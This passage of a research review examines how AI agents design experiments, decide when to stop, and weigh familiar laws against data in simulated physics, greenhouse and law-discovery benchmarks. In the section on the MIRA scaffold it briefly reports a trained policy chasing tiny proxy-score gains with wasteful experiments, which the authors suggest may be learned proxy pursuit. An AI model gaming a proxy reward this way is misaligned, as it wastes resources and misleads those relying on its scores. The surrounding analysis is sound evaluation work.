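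The most promising remedy so far tests several rival laws at once instead of sorting tests into compatible and incompatible ones. *EvoBelief* (2026), a scaffold published in October, records each rival law's prediction before an experiment, then eliminates every law whose prediction the result contradicts. One well-chosen experiment can remove several rivals, as 1-3-5 does in the list of four. On tasks in a simulated reactor, the scaffold scored higher for knowledge of the hidden law than a plain one that alternates reasoning and acting, by 58 percentage points on the easier set of tasks and 33 on the harder set. The samples are small, and the 58-point gain could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 83. EvoBelief also accepts a law only after the law has correctly predicted a new result, so some of the gain may come from this stricter standard and not from better experiments.

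## Redundant experiments and experiments that separate no hypotheses

An agent can waste experiments by making only compatible tests, but an agent with no favourite hypothesis can waste them too. Suppose the candidate force laws are again 1/r, 1/r², 1/r³ and the screened force, which all equal 1 at distance 1, and the agent has measured a force of 1 there. Measuring there again with an accurate instrument would repeat a settled measurement. Moving the second body to a new direction at the same distance would not separate the laws, since each depends only on distance. Taking twenty readings between distances 9 and 11 would cover too narrow a range, because the instrument reads roughly zero there for three of the four laws.

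Repeated experiments are easy to find in a run's log. Experiments that vary only an irrelevant variable, or vary a relevant one over too narrow a range, are harder to notice because their settings do change. To find them, an evaluator has to work out what each remaining hypothesis predicted for each experiment.

Checking a seemingly irrelevant variable once can still be worthwhile. One DiscoverPhysics world adds a steady drift in a single direction, which an agent could detect by moving its test particles around even if none of its candidate laws involves direction. One such check can help reveal that the agent's list of hypotheses is incomplete, but a tenth check adds very little.

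### When repetition is right

Karim and Keon found that Claude Opus 4.7 used 75% of its measurements on candidates it had already measured. Whether such repeats are wasteful depends on the noise. If each reading has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the average of n readings has a standard error of σ/√n, so halving the standard error takes four times as many readings.

Suppose the agent has narrowed its candidate laws to 1/r³ and the screened force. At distance 2, the two laws predict 0.125 and 0.184, and σ is 0.06. The agent averages its readings and picks the law whose prediction is closer.

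| Readings at distance 2 | Standard error | Chance of picking the wrong law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 16% |
| 16 | 0.015 | 2.5% |
| 64 | 0.0075 | under 0.01% |

The first 16 readings are worth taking, but most of the next 48 repeat a measurement that is already settled. At distance 1, no number of repeats would help.

Changing an experiment can reveal a weak force in far fewer runs than repeating the same one. Wiemann and colleagues raised the noise in the world with the steady drift to 50% of the natural variation of the paths. Claude Opus 4.7 ran the same experiment twice, got very different positions, and considered whether the cause was noise or chaotic motion. It estimated the error at about 3 units per position, and calculated that a plausible force would move a resting particle only 0.0125 units in half a second. Reducing the error to the size of that movement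 by averaging alone would take about (3/0.0125)², or 58,000, repeats. Over ten seconds, though, the same force would move the particle about 5 units, enough to detect with a few repeats. Opus planned to repeat long runs and to average over the twenty particles orbiting in that world. Its explanations still scored highly at this noise level. In a world with only two particles, scores collapsed once the noise passed 20%.

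### Experiments in the wrong place

Wiemann and colleagues describe two runs of Claude Opus 4.7 that differ only in the random seed. In both, the force falls off as 1/r and its strength varies over time as cos(πt/2). The force attracts at first, vanishes at time 1, repels most strongly at time 2, and returns to its starting value at time 4.

In the successful run, the first round of experiments showed velocities that rose and fell. Opus then chose much longer measurement times, concluded that the force depends on time, fitted a law and submitted it after four rounds. In the failed run, Opus guessed a constant 1/r force from the early part of the motion and switched to very short measurement times. When a request to fit the law failed with an error, it chose even shorter times. It submitted the constant law in round five of a possible sixteen.

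The failure had more to do with when the agent took measurements than with how many measurement times it used, though Wiemann and colleagues attribute it to too few times. The force stays within 5% of its starting strength until time 0.2, so a hundred readings in that interval could distinguish 1/r from 1/r² but still leave the agent unable to tell a constant force from an oscillating one.

In another world, the particle's acceleration is proportional to p₁/p₂, where p₁ is the strength of the source and p₂ is the particle's inertia. One Opus run never varied p₂ alone, with p₁ and the distance held fixed, and it left p₂ out of the law after concluding that it had no effect. A third world has thirty fixed sources of three hidden kinds, one of which repels. Opus and GPT-5.5 measured the combined pull from far away but never released a particle close to a single source, which would have revealed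 that source's strength. All ten of their runs in this world failed, and each run assigned the same strength to all thirty sources.

Wiemann and colleagues had Opus assign one main cause to each run on the eleven public worlds whose predictions missed the accuracy threshold. Opus attributed 8 of its own 30 failures and 1 of GPT-5.5's 20 to a failure to design experiments that separate competing hypotheses. These counts are rough because Opus did the classifying and each run received only one main cause. GPT-5.5's lower count also doesn't show that it chooses better experiments, because the main cause in 9 of its 20 failures was that it never considered the right kind of law, and an agent can't design an experiment to test a law it hasn't thought of.

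### Replacing the agent's choices with random ones

The random mode of DiscoverPhysics, in which the simulator picks the starting conditions, gives more direct evidence about the choice of experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better with their own experiments than with random ones. Opus's pass rate, explanations and predictions kept improving as its allowance grew from 2 rounds to 16. GPT-5.5 gave better explanations and predictions than Opus when limited to 2, 4 or 8 rounds. Beyond 4 rounds, however, its prediction error kept falling but its pass rate and explanations did not improve significantly. Wiemann and colleagues conclude that Opus used its experiments more wisely. They suspect that GPT-5.5 settles on a law early and uses later rounds to refine the law's numbers.

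For the open models, chosen and random experiments gave similar results. Wiemann and colleagues take this as a sign that these models do not make real use of their experimental budget, which is plausible. However, the open models passed between 0% and 4.5% of worlds on a single attempt, and an agent that can't turn good data into a law will score close to zero however its experiments are chosen. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the weakest models' choices. It may also miss errors like the one in the oscillating world, which came from the measurement times rather than the particles' starting positions.

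Random experiments are also harder to beat than they sound. In Unsatz, Ji and colleagues ran experiments with random settings in 40 worlds without built-in randomness, then gave the fitting program the true form of each law so that it only had to estimate the coefficients. The fitted laws passed the held-out tests in 27 of the 40 worlds. Random data are therefore often good enough for an investigator who already knows the form of the law. Choosing experiments carefully probably matters more while the form is still unknown.

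### Training an agent to choose its investigations

In *Learning What to Investigate Next*, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model this choice directly. At each step of their two-level scaffold, MIRA, an *outer policy* reads selected evidence from a permanent research record, then either writes a work order or ends the investigation. The work order states a question, an approach and a criterion for success. A fresh agent with no memory of earlier steps carries out the order, which may take many experiments, and adds its results to the record.

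Even without training, this arrangement reduced repetition on 30 hard mathematical proofs. Samanta and colleagues measured the share of consecutive steps that stayed with the same approach. It was 0.96 when GPT-5.5 answered directly and 0.77 when the same model ran inside MIRA. The average score rose from 67% to 100%. However, the direct version made up most of that difference when it was forced to keep writing until it had produced as much text as MIRA, so persistence explains more of the gain than variety does.

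Samanta and colleagues then trained the outer policy by reinforcement learning and left the rest of the scaffold unchanged. After each investigation, the environment computed a quality score q between 0 and 1 and rewarded any improvement on the best score so far. In the physics worlds, which they adapted from DiscoverPhysics, the score was

q = 0.95 / (1 + √(m/v)),

where m is the mean squared error of the current law on the paths the agent has collected, and v is the variance of the positions. This is a *proxy* for the final score, which depends on held-out paths and a judged explanation.

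With this reward, an experiment that only rules out a rival law earns no reward when the agent runs it, because the benefit comes later, when the agent fits a better law. To give such experiments credit, the same model also learned to forecast how much improvement was still to come, and training favoured decisions that led to more improvement than forecast. The model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen, trained on 300 investigations, split equally among physics worlds, fitting equations to data, and improving small neural networks.

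Samanta and colleagues compared the trained and untrained policies on 100 physics worlds. GPT-5.5 labelled the behaviour in each run without being told which policy had produced it.

| Behaviour found at least once in a physics run | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Minor variations of an unproductive idea | 51% | 23% |
| Stopping too early | 27% | 6% |
| An experiment that separates rival laws | 15% | 28% |
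| Revising the proposed mechanism | 22% | 51% |
| Testing an edge case | 4% | 13% |

The trained policy scored higher in 65 of the 100 worlds and the untrained one in 26, but the number of perfect scores rose only from eight to ten. Most of the improvement was in partly correct laws. In 72% of the trained policy's runs, the judge still found no experiment that separated rival laws.

The change in behaviour seems real, but its size is uncertain. The judge assigned these labels after seeing the final scores, so it may have been more likely to find good practice in runs that ended well. The comparison also used the same physics worlds as training, although the runs were new. A fourth kind of task, in which the agent has to work out which variables cause which others, provides some evidence of transfer. The policy was not trained on that task, although its forecasts were, and it solved 84 of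 100 cases, compared with 76 for the untrained version. In one case, its causal diagram still had three errors, and it chose two interventions that were enough to correct all of them.

In one pair of physics runs, both policies had found a plausible dependence on distance but did not know how the force depended on p₂. The untrained policy stopped after five investigations with 14 rounds of experiments unused. The trained policy believed the force was proportional to p₁/√p₂, but it eventually ordered a round that varied p₂ alone and found that the force was proportional to p₁/p₂. Varying p₂ separates the two formulas, which agree when p₂ is 1 but differ by a factor of two when p₂ is 4. The trained policy scored 1.000 and the untrained one 0.005.

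In another pair, training appears to have done harm. The trained policy's agent had already found the correct inverse-square law when the policy told it to collect more varied paths to raise a proxy score. Six rounds of experiments raised that score by 0.006. The policy used all 15 of its rounds and finished with a score of 0.00085. The untrained policy checked how the force changed with distance, sign and magnitude, kept the inverse-square law and scored 1.000. Extra data can't make a correct law wrong, so something must also have gone wrong in the law or code that the trained policy's agent submitted. The extra experiments were wasteful in any case, because they no longer separated any competing laws. Samanta and colleagues suggest that a policy rewarded for small gains in a proxy could learn to pursue them, though they note that one pair of runs can't establish this. They propose that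 every request for a resource-intensive experiment state which laws the experiment is meant to distinguish.

### A year of greenhouse experiments

Wasted experiments do more harm when each one takes months. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) gives agents four simulated greenhouse compartments for one year. A crop takes 180 days, and the agent can't change its settings for temperature, light, ventilation and carbon dioxide after planting. It can take readings while the crop grows, but learns the profit only at the end. After a year, it recommends one combination of settings, and the evaluator calculates the profit those settings would earn in three years of weather the agent has not seen.

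Ding and Feng tested three low-cost models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, on 48 sites whose crop variety and equipment were hidden. Nearly all the agents ran the year as two batches. In 94–100% of the campaigns that allowed readings during growth, they planted nothing new until the first batch had finished. By the time they made a planting decision that the readings could have informed, they already had the actual profits. In one campaign, DeepSeek grew two crops under the same settings, checked on them repeatedly for half a year, and only then planted one crop with more heat and light and one with less. Both did worse, so it recommended its original settings.

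The rules allowed a better schedule, in which an agent plants two compartments in January and the other two in spring, using readings from the first pair to choose the settings for the second. Ding and Feng built a comparison method that does this with *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next settings by how much they are expected to improve on the best result. This method clearly beat all three language models.

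| Method | Profit of initial settings (€/m²) | Profit of final settings (€/m²) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 29.34 | 33.62 | 4.28 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 | 1.27 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 | 2.05 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 | 2.65 |

The final gaps range from €3.99 to €5.60 per square metre, but the comparison was unequal. The optimiser started from a standard grower's setting that the language models did not have, and Ding and Feng had tuned its statistical model on other sites. In a pilot on eight sites, a plain version without this help finished €7.30 below the standard setting. The language models finished between €1.32 below and €0.28 above it on the test sites. The result is therefore evidence for an optimiser with good prior knowledge of greenhouses, not for Bayesian optimisation in general.

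The two-batch schedule may not have caused much of the gap either. Ding and Feng ran every method a second time without access to readings during growth, and none did significantly worse, not even the optimiser, which had used the readings to choose its mid-season crops. The readings apparently added little information beyond the final profits. The agents also don't seem to have lost much by misreading their results. When Ding and Feng gave the evidence from a finished campaign to the other methods, the new recommendations were not significantly better on average. The poorer starting points and the choice of settings to try are therefore the likelier causes.

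### Experiments that did separate explanations

Agents sometimes choose experiments that separate hypotheses very well. In one LongChang scene, GPT-6 Astra saw a red ball and a blue ball collide and change colours, then collide again and change back. Colliding balls might exchange colours, or each might independently flip between red and blue. Another collision between a red ball and a blue one would have been useless, because both explanations predict the same result. Astra collided two red balls instead. Under the exchange rule both should stay red, and under the flipping rule both should turn blue. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

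Yang and colleagues contrast this with a weaker experiment that DeepSeek-Flash ran in the scene with ordinary physics. The model gave a ball equal pushes on different floor tiles, saw it travel farther on a grey one, and concluded that grey tiles have less friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result equally well. Starting the ball from rest each time would have separated the two explanations.

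Unsatz provides evidence from more models. Agents there can buy an assay, which reads a latent state. If a world has two latent states, an assay of a third returns nothing. Requesting a state beyond the last therefore separates hypotheses about the number of hidden variables, which is hard to determine by fitting curves. Ji and colleagues examined 162 investigations by nine agents in worlds with latent states. The agents bought at least one assay in 122 of them and requested a state beyond the last in 76.

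GPT 6 Astra used this information well in an ecological world. Its assays showed that there were exactly two latent states. As new data came in, it kept fitting models with one and two hidden resources side by side, and its final law passed the held-out tests.

However, only 19 of the 162 investigations solved their world. Final laws with the correct number of latent states passed at almost the same rate (8 of 69) as the rest (11 of 93). The agents had often run the right experiment to count the latent states, but they still had to work out how those states change and affect everything else.

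## Stopping before the question is settled

An agent that chooses good experiments can still stop too soon. For example, an agent choosing among the four candidate force laws might measure at distance 10, rule out 1/r, and submit the inverse square law even though two other laws fit its data equally well. Whether that is a mistake depends on the resources another measurement would use and how much a right answer matters.

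### When another experiment is worth its cost

The basic rule is to keep experimenting while the expected gain from the next experiment exceeds the penalty for running it. Suppose two laws remain, a right answer earns 100 points, a wrong one earns nothing, and a decisive experiment carries a penalty of 5 points. If the more likely law has probability p, an agent that answers now can expect 100p points. An agent that runs the experiment first will always answer correctly and score 95.

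| Probabilities of the two laws | Answer now | Test, then answer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 80 | 95 | Test |
| 95% and 5% | 95 | 95 | Either |
| 97% and 3% | 97 | 95 | Answer |

The experiment adds 100(1 − p) to the expected value of the answer, which is more than 5 whenever p is below 95%. An agent that stops at 97% is right to stop, even though it will be wrong three times in a hundred. A wrong final law therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent stopped too early.

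Higher stakes justify more testing. If submitting a wrong law also did damage worth 100, answering at 97% confidence would be worth only 97 − 3 = 94, and the agent should test. A smaller deduction for each test also justifies more testing. In most hidden-law worlds, the score doesn't depend on how much of the experiment budget the agent uses, so the agent should continue as long as any experiment within the remaining budget might change its answer.

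An agent that considers only its next experiment can stop too early. Suppose two possible laws have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a correct answer earns 100 points, and the agent can take noisy readings that each point to the true law 75% of the time. One reading provides 0.12 bits of information but can't change the agent's answer, because even if it points to the less likely law, the other law still has a probability of 57%. With two readings, the agent would change its answer if both pointed to the less likely law, which raises the expected value of its answer from 80 to 86.25 points. If each reading deducts 1 point, an agent that looks one step ahead stops, while one that looks two steps ahead correctly continues.

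Like expected information gain, this calculation ignores the chance that every listed law is wrong, so an agent that relies on it will tend to stop too early. Suppose the agent assigns 97% to one of its two laws and 3% to the other, but there is a 10% chance that neither is right. Answering now is then worth about 87. Testing would still be worth 95 if the experiment could also reveal that both laws are wrong and the agent could then work out the right one from its data.

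*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a program with a safeguard against stopping too early. The program keeps a weighted list of candidate laws, picks the experiment that should best distinguish between them, and checks its best law against the data. If the error is too large, a language model proposes more laws. However, the program runs a fixed number of experiments, such as 22 in each simulated chemistry world after three initial ones, so unlike most language-model agents, it never has to decide when to stop.

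### Short investigations in LongChang

In LongChang, the agent can end its exploration on any turn. The percentages that Yang and colleagues report are consistent with three runs per scene, which makes 45 runs per agent, 42 of them in scenes with an altered law. These are the results for five of the twelve agents:

| Agent | Average turns | Runs that ended before turn 100 | Correct laws | Discoveries |
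|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 10.9 | 45 of 45 | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 39.3 | 45 of 45 | 8 of 42 | 7 of 42 |
| Grok-4.7 | 85.2 | 11 of 45 | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 85.8 | 45 of 45 | 7 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| GLM-5.3 | 91.6 | 44 of 45 | 2 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

Yang and colleagues count any run that ends before turn 100 as stopping early. GLM-5.3 almost always stopped early by that measure, but it used 92 turns on average, so the average number of turns is more informative.

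Eleven turns gave Gemini-3.7-Flash little chance to follow up on what it saw, but more turns might not have helped. In the scene where a red ball drifts north except for ten seconds after a push or throw, it saw the ball start moving again and continued with the tests it had planned. GPT-6-Astra saw a similar restart and postponed a planned collision to investigate. It timed the delay, checked whether pushing the blue ball also paused the red one, and discovered the law.

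GPT-6-Astra often stopped with a partial answer, and its runs left about 60 turns unused on average. Its experiments supported the claims in 41 of its 42 reports, but only 8 reports stated the altered law correctly and completely. In one scene, red balls attract each other with a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. GPT-6-Astra showed that the balls it tested attract each other, but it did not establish how the force depends on distance or whether it acts on other red balls. Releasing the balls from one brick apart and then from two could have helped it work out the dependence on distance, since the force differs by a factor of four.

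Yang and colleagues tested whether a larger budget would help by running GPT-6-Astra with limits of 100 and 500 turns. It used about 40 turns either way, and made 7 discoveries with the lower limit and 6 with the higher one. The published exploration prompt does not mention the limit. Unless the agent was told the limit some other way, the two conditions were identical until turn 100, and the difference of one discovery is due to chance.

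| GPT-6-Astra's condition | Average turns | Discoveries in 42 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Free exploration | 39.3 | 7 |
| With a stated task and a clue | 30.9 | 12 |
| Without tool-building | 38.7 | 2 |
| Separate comparison, limit of 100 turns | 42.2 | 7 |
| Separate comparison, limit of 500 turns | 41.4 | 6 |

The comparison shows that the limit of 100 experiments did not end these runs. It can't show whether another 60 would have helped, because the agent never ran them. Testing that would require making the agent continue. Forcing GPT-5.5 to keep writing raised its scores on the mathematical proofs described earlier.

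Without the ability to build tools, the agent took about the same number of turns but made 2 discoveries instead of 7. These numbers are also small, but they suggest that what an agent can do with a turn matters as well as how many turns it takes.

### Whether the agent lacked a reason to continue

One could object that LongChang's open-ended instructions give the agent no reason to keep experimenting. Without a question to answer, it can't judge how useful another experiment would be, and after 40 turns it may have done what the prompt asked.

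The guided runs partially test this objection. In these runs, the agent is also told that the world may or may not contain laws beyond ordinary physics, instructed to identify and verify any it finds, and given a clue about the scene. If GPT-6-Astra had been stopping early because it had no task, it should have explored longer when given one. Instead, its average fell from 39.3 turns to 30.9, while its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%.

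The agent failed in 30 of the 42 guided runs, and the overall average implies that those 30 runs used at most about 46 turns on average. So even with a task and a clue, the agent stopped with more than half of its turns left, on average. Successful runs might be shorter because the clue told the agent where to look, but that doesn't explain why the failed runs ended early.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Yang and colleagues added the task and the clue together, so the task might have lengthened the runs while the clue shortened them. Also, the number of runs with a discovery rose only from 7 to 12. If the guidance had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about three times in ten.

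Other agents also provide evidence against the objection. Claude-Opus-5 and GLM-5.3 explored for more than 85 turns with the same open-ended prompt. Agents with an explicit task also stop early. In the physics worlds, they stopped prematurely in 27% of runs before training cut the rate to 6%.

Even so, the objection may be partly right about GPT-6-Astra. It uses 93% of its budget on average in Unsatz, where the prompt states the budget and the scoring rule and the agent can see how much budget remains. Perhaps this information makes it work longer, but that is only a guess, because Unsatz and LongChang differ in many other ways. Showing the remaining turns in LongChang would be an easy way to test it.

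### A code interpreter and early settling

Zheng and colleagues report that giving an agent better tools can also make it settle on an answer too early. They ran eleven models on NewtonBench with and without a code interpreter, which let the agent write and run Python programs whenever it chose. They included the interpreter to handle the arithmetic, so that scores would depend more on the ability to discover laws.

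| Model | Symbolic accuracy without code | With code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1% | 14.7% | +9.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 18.9% | +13.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.9% | 13.3% | +4.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 28.5% | 31.4% | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9% | 33.7% | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 37.4% | −6.0 |
| o4-mini | 47.8% | 45.1% | −2.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 50.6% | 40.9% | −9.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.1% | 48.1% | −5.0 |
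| Gemini-2.5-pro | 65.4% | 63.7% | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 73.3% | −2.6 |

With code, all five models that had scored below 40% without it improved, and all six that had scored above 40% got worse. Each figure is an average over four runs. The drops for Gemini-2.5-flash, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini are much larger than the variation between runs. Each of the other three drops could be chance, although it would be surprising for all six models to get worse by chance. The two strongest models lost the least, so the harm does not simply grow with ability.

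Zheng and colleagues think that weaker models gain from code because arithmetic was holding them back, while stronger models use it to fit formulas and then settle for one that is good enough. The hard version of the altered gravity law, (m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5, shows how this could happen. If the agent has only tried masses within 20% of each other, the formula 4m₁m₂/r^1.5 matches every measurement to within 1%, so the agent may well submit it. One more experiment, with masses of 1 and 10, would have exposed the error, because the two formulas then differ by a factor of three.

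To test the explanation, Zheng and colleagues varied how many times four of the models could run code. The largest changes came when the limit rose from zero to one. They also counted words in the written reasoning of Gemini-2.5-flash and Qwen3-235B, the only models in the comparison whose reasoning they could read. They treated phrases such as "what if" and "alternatively" as signs of exploration, and words such as "confirm" and "verify" as signs of exploitation, meaning work on the current best answer. With one use of code, the share of exploration words dropped sharply for Gemini-2.5-flash but stayed about the same for Qwen3-235B.

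GPT-5-mini used 69% of its code for fitting functions and 17% for arithmetic, while the weaker GPT-4.1 used 26% for fitting and 46% for arithmetic.

The word counts are a weak measure of early stopping. An agent that writes "verify" may be about to run the experiment that would expose its error, and the counts don't show how many experiments it left unused. Zheng and colleagues describe these results as correlational.

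The explanation fits Gemini-2.5-flash best. It had the largest drop in accuracy, and its average output fell by 45% when it had code, from about 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 18,000. The output of the other five models that got worse changed by no more than about 11%, so there is less reason to think they gave up sooner. Prediction errors barely changed for four of the six, as expected if they submitted formulas that fit well but had the wrong form. But errors rose by about half for GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-flash.

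All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence about newer ones is indirect. On *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of 100 research-level mathematics questions, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 without an interpreter and 90 with one. This suggests that code helps, but the second run also used a higher reasoning effort, and the questions do not involve discovering a law by experiment. GPT-5.5 had a fitting tool in DiscoverPhysics, yet Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it settled on an answer early. It is therefore unclear whether an interpreter still lowers the scores of strong models on tasks like NewtonBench.

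### Spending the budget without finding the law

If early stopping were the main problem, agents that use more of their budgets should make more discoveries. Unsatz is a good place to check, because unspent units earn nothing. Ji and colleagues report these averages:

| Agent | Budget spent | Worlds solved, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 93% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84% | 38 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 88% | 24 |
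| Grok 4.6 | 77% | 23 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 66% | 23 |
| GLM 5.3 | 83% | 22 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 90% | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 90% | 17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53% | 17 |

GPT 6 Astra solved the most worlds and spent the most. In one ecology world that it solved, it finished with 1 of its 243 budget units left, when every experiment used at least 2. But DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 spent nearly as much and solved only about a third as many worlds. Kimi K3 solved no more worlds than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which left almost half of its budget unspent. Across the nine agents, the rank correlation between spending and worlds solved is about 0.3, which could easily be chance with so few agents.

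The models also left budget unspent for different reasons. Half of Qwen 3.8 Max's investigations ended because it reached a limit on conversation or output length, so some of its budget went unspent without a decision to stop. Gemini 3.8 Flash never reached either limit.

Even Gemini 3.8 Flash usually used enough of its budget to get good data. A full budget covers 2.5 to 4 sufficient sets of experiments, so 53% of it would cover between 1.3 and 2.1. When Ji and colleagues fitted the true structure to the data from failed investigations, the data did not determine the law's coefficients in 9 of 63 failures for Gemini, 5 of 62 for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, 6 of 63 for Kimi K3 and none of 32 for GPT 6 Astra. Gemini may have failed in a few worlds because it stopped early, but most of its failures had another cause.

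Additional experiments can be followed by a worse answer. After 31 experiments in one world with built-in randomness, Muse Spark 1.3 submitted a law that would have passed the held-out tests, with an error of 0.023 against a limit of 0.04. It then ran 13 more experiments and resubmitted the same structure with refitted coefficients. The error rose to 0.071, and the world counted as unsolved. Agents replaced a passing law with a failing one in only 7 of 720 investigations.

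Similarly, in LongChang, Grok-4.7 used all 100 turns in 34 of its 45 runs and discovered nothing. Its other 11 runs lasted about 39 turns on average, roughly as long as GPT-6-Astra's. The number of turns can also overstate how much an agent did. A third of Kimi-K3's actions failed, wasting about 27 of the 84 turns in its average run, while GPT-6-Astra lost less than one turn per run to failed actions.

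How much of its budget an agent uses is therefore a poor guide to whether it stopped at the right time. An unused budget indicates premature stopping only if the agent chose to stop and had enough left for an experiment that might have changed its answer. Claude Opus 4.7 met both conditions in its failed run in the oscillating world of DiscoverPhysics. It chose to stop with eleven rounds left, and measuring the motion for longer would have contradicted its constant force law. An agent that uses its whole budget may also fail to settle the question, if its experiments could not distinguish between the remaining laws or if it never thought of the right one.

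In an open-ended project, where nobody knows the true law, a supervisor could ask the agent which other laws still fit its data when it stopped, and how much effort the easiest experiment to distinguish them would have taken.

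## Familiar laws preferred to the collected data

An agent can run enough good experiments and still submit a law that its data contradict, because it favored a law it already knew. Relying on prior knowledge can be reasonable. A physicist who measured an exponent of 1.5 for gravity in a lab would suspect the apparatus before doubting Newton's law, and would almost certainly be right. Whether an agent was wrong to choose a familiar law depends on how much reason it had to expect that law and how strongly the data count against it.

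### When the data should win

Bayes' rule combines the two. The odds between two laws after an experiment equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result under one law divided by its probability under the other. Suppose an agent considers a familiar law 1000 times as likely as a rival, and each experiment gives a result three times as probable under the rival.

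| Experiments | Combined likelihood ratio for the rival | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1000 to 1 for the familiar law |
| 3 | 27 | 37 to 1 for the familiar law |
| 6 | 729 | 1.4 to 1 for the familiar law |
| 7 | 2,187 | 2.2 to 1 for the rival |
| 10 | 59,049 | 59 to 1 for the rival |

The agent is right to prefer the familiar law after six experiments but not after seven. The odds are still close at that point, so it should keep measuring if it can.

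In the altered gravity world, a ratio as low as 3 to 1 implies a rather poor instrument. If the force is 1 at distance 1, Newton's law predicts 0.25 at distance 2 and the true law predicts 0.354. When the random error's standard deviation is 0.07, a typical reading at distance 2 favours the true law by about 3 to 1. When it is 0.02, a typical reading favours the true law by more than 600,000 to 1, so one experiment is enough to choose between them. An agent with accurate instruments therefore seldom has a good reason to keep a familiar law that its measurements contradict.

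Both laws predict the same force at distance 1, so the likelihood ratio there is 1. An agent that measured only at that distance would be right to keep Newton's law, and its mistake would be its choice of experiments.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the errors in the readings are independent. An instrument that reads 41% too high at distance 2 would give 0.354 every time under Newton's law. If the agent thinks such a fault is ten times as likely as an altered law, repeating the measurement gives it no reason to change its mind. It needs a different experiment, such as measuring at distance 4 or checking the instrument on a known force.

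The starting odds should also depend on the prompt. Asking an agent to discover a hidden law gives it some reason to expect an unfamiliar one, so odds of 1000 to 1 for the textbook law would be too high. In LongChang, where the prompt only invites the agent to explore, high odds for ordinary physics are more reasonable.

An agent may weigh the data but keep the familiar law after another law has become more probable, or it may ignore the data entirely. Ignoring the data is worse, because more evidence would not help. To tell the two errors apart, an evaluator has to look at the agent's calculations or change the evidence and see whether the answer changes.

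### The drag law that an agent's own fit contradicted

In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) directly compared familiar and altered laws using a benchmark called Synthetic Universes. It pairs each familiar world with an altered one that has the same kind of observations and the same task, so that only the law differs. The agent, a version of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with Python tools, receives a table of observations and has to state the law. The variables have neutral names, and the prompt never mentions gravity or springs.

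Chauhan scores each law in two ways. The first is prediction: the evaluator runs the submitted law on a continuation of the observed motion and on a new starting position, and the normalised error must stay within 0.10 on both. The second is whether the law has the right form, including the exponent where there is one. These are the results for the altered worlds in the four families that Chauhan considers sound:

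| Family | Familiar law | Altered law | Good predictions | Right form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Force grows as x | Force grows as x^1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gravity | 1/r² | 1/r^2.3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag | Force grows as v | Force grows as v^1.6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pendulum | sin θ | sin θ, times a factor that grows with the swing | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

In one drag trial, the agent fitted a law with a free exponent and got about 1.54, close to the true 1.6. It then submitted linear drag (exponent 1) because it judged this simpler. The submitted law had errors of 0.023 on the continuation and 0.084 on the new start, so it passed the prediction test. A benchmark that scored only predictions would have counted this trial as a success.

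Preferring a simple law can be sensible, because a law with more adjustable numbers fits noise better. The *Bayesian information criterion*, a common way to allow for this, adds a penalty of ln N for each fitted number, where N is the number of measurements. With 100 measurements, the penalty for a free exponent is 4.6, so it is worth including if it reduces the squared error by about 4.5% or more. The agent could also have fixed the exponent at 1.5, which is nearly as simple as 1 and much closer to its own fit.

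Chauhan planned to calculate this criterion for every altered world but had not finished, so it is unclear how strongly the drag data favoured the higher exponent. They may not have favoured it by much, because both laws describe an object that gradually slows down. Halving the speed halves linear drag and cuts the altered drag to about a third, but adjusting the coefficient hides much of that difference. The case still shows an agent finding an answer close to the truth and then discarding it for the textbook version.

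One pendulum trial is probably a different kind of failure. The agent submitted an acceleration of −1.539θ, which leaves out both the sine and the extra factor, yet the law's errors on the two tests were only 0.002 and 0.007. The tests evidently barely distinguished this law from the true one, and the observations may not have either. In that case, the agent needed data from larger swings, which it had no way to request.

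### Gravity that the agent did not force into Newton's law

The agent recovered the unfamiliar gravity exponent in four of five trials. This counts against the explanation that it simply held on to familiar laws, because it should then have done worst on gravity, where the inverse-square law is so well known. In one of the four trials, it used the turning of the orbit to reject an exponent of 2 and estimated 2.30.

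Under an inverse-square force, a planet retraces the same ellipse on every lap. Under a force of 1/r^2.3, the point of closest approach in a nearly circular orbit shifts by about 70 degrees per lap. Adjusting the coefficient of an inverse-square law can't produce that shift. So the likelihood ratio for the altered law was probably far larger in the gravity trials than in the drag trials, and a large ratio can overcome even a strong preference for Newton's law. With only five trials in each family, though, a gap as large as four successes versus one would arise by chance about one time in five.

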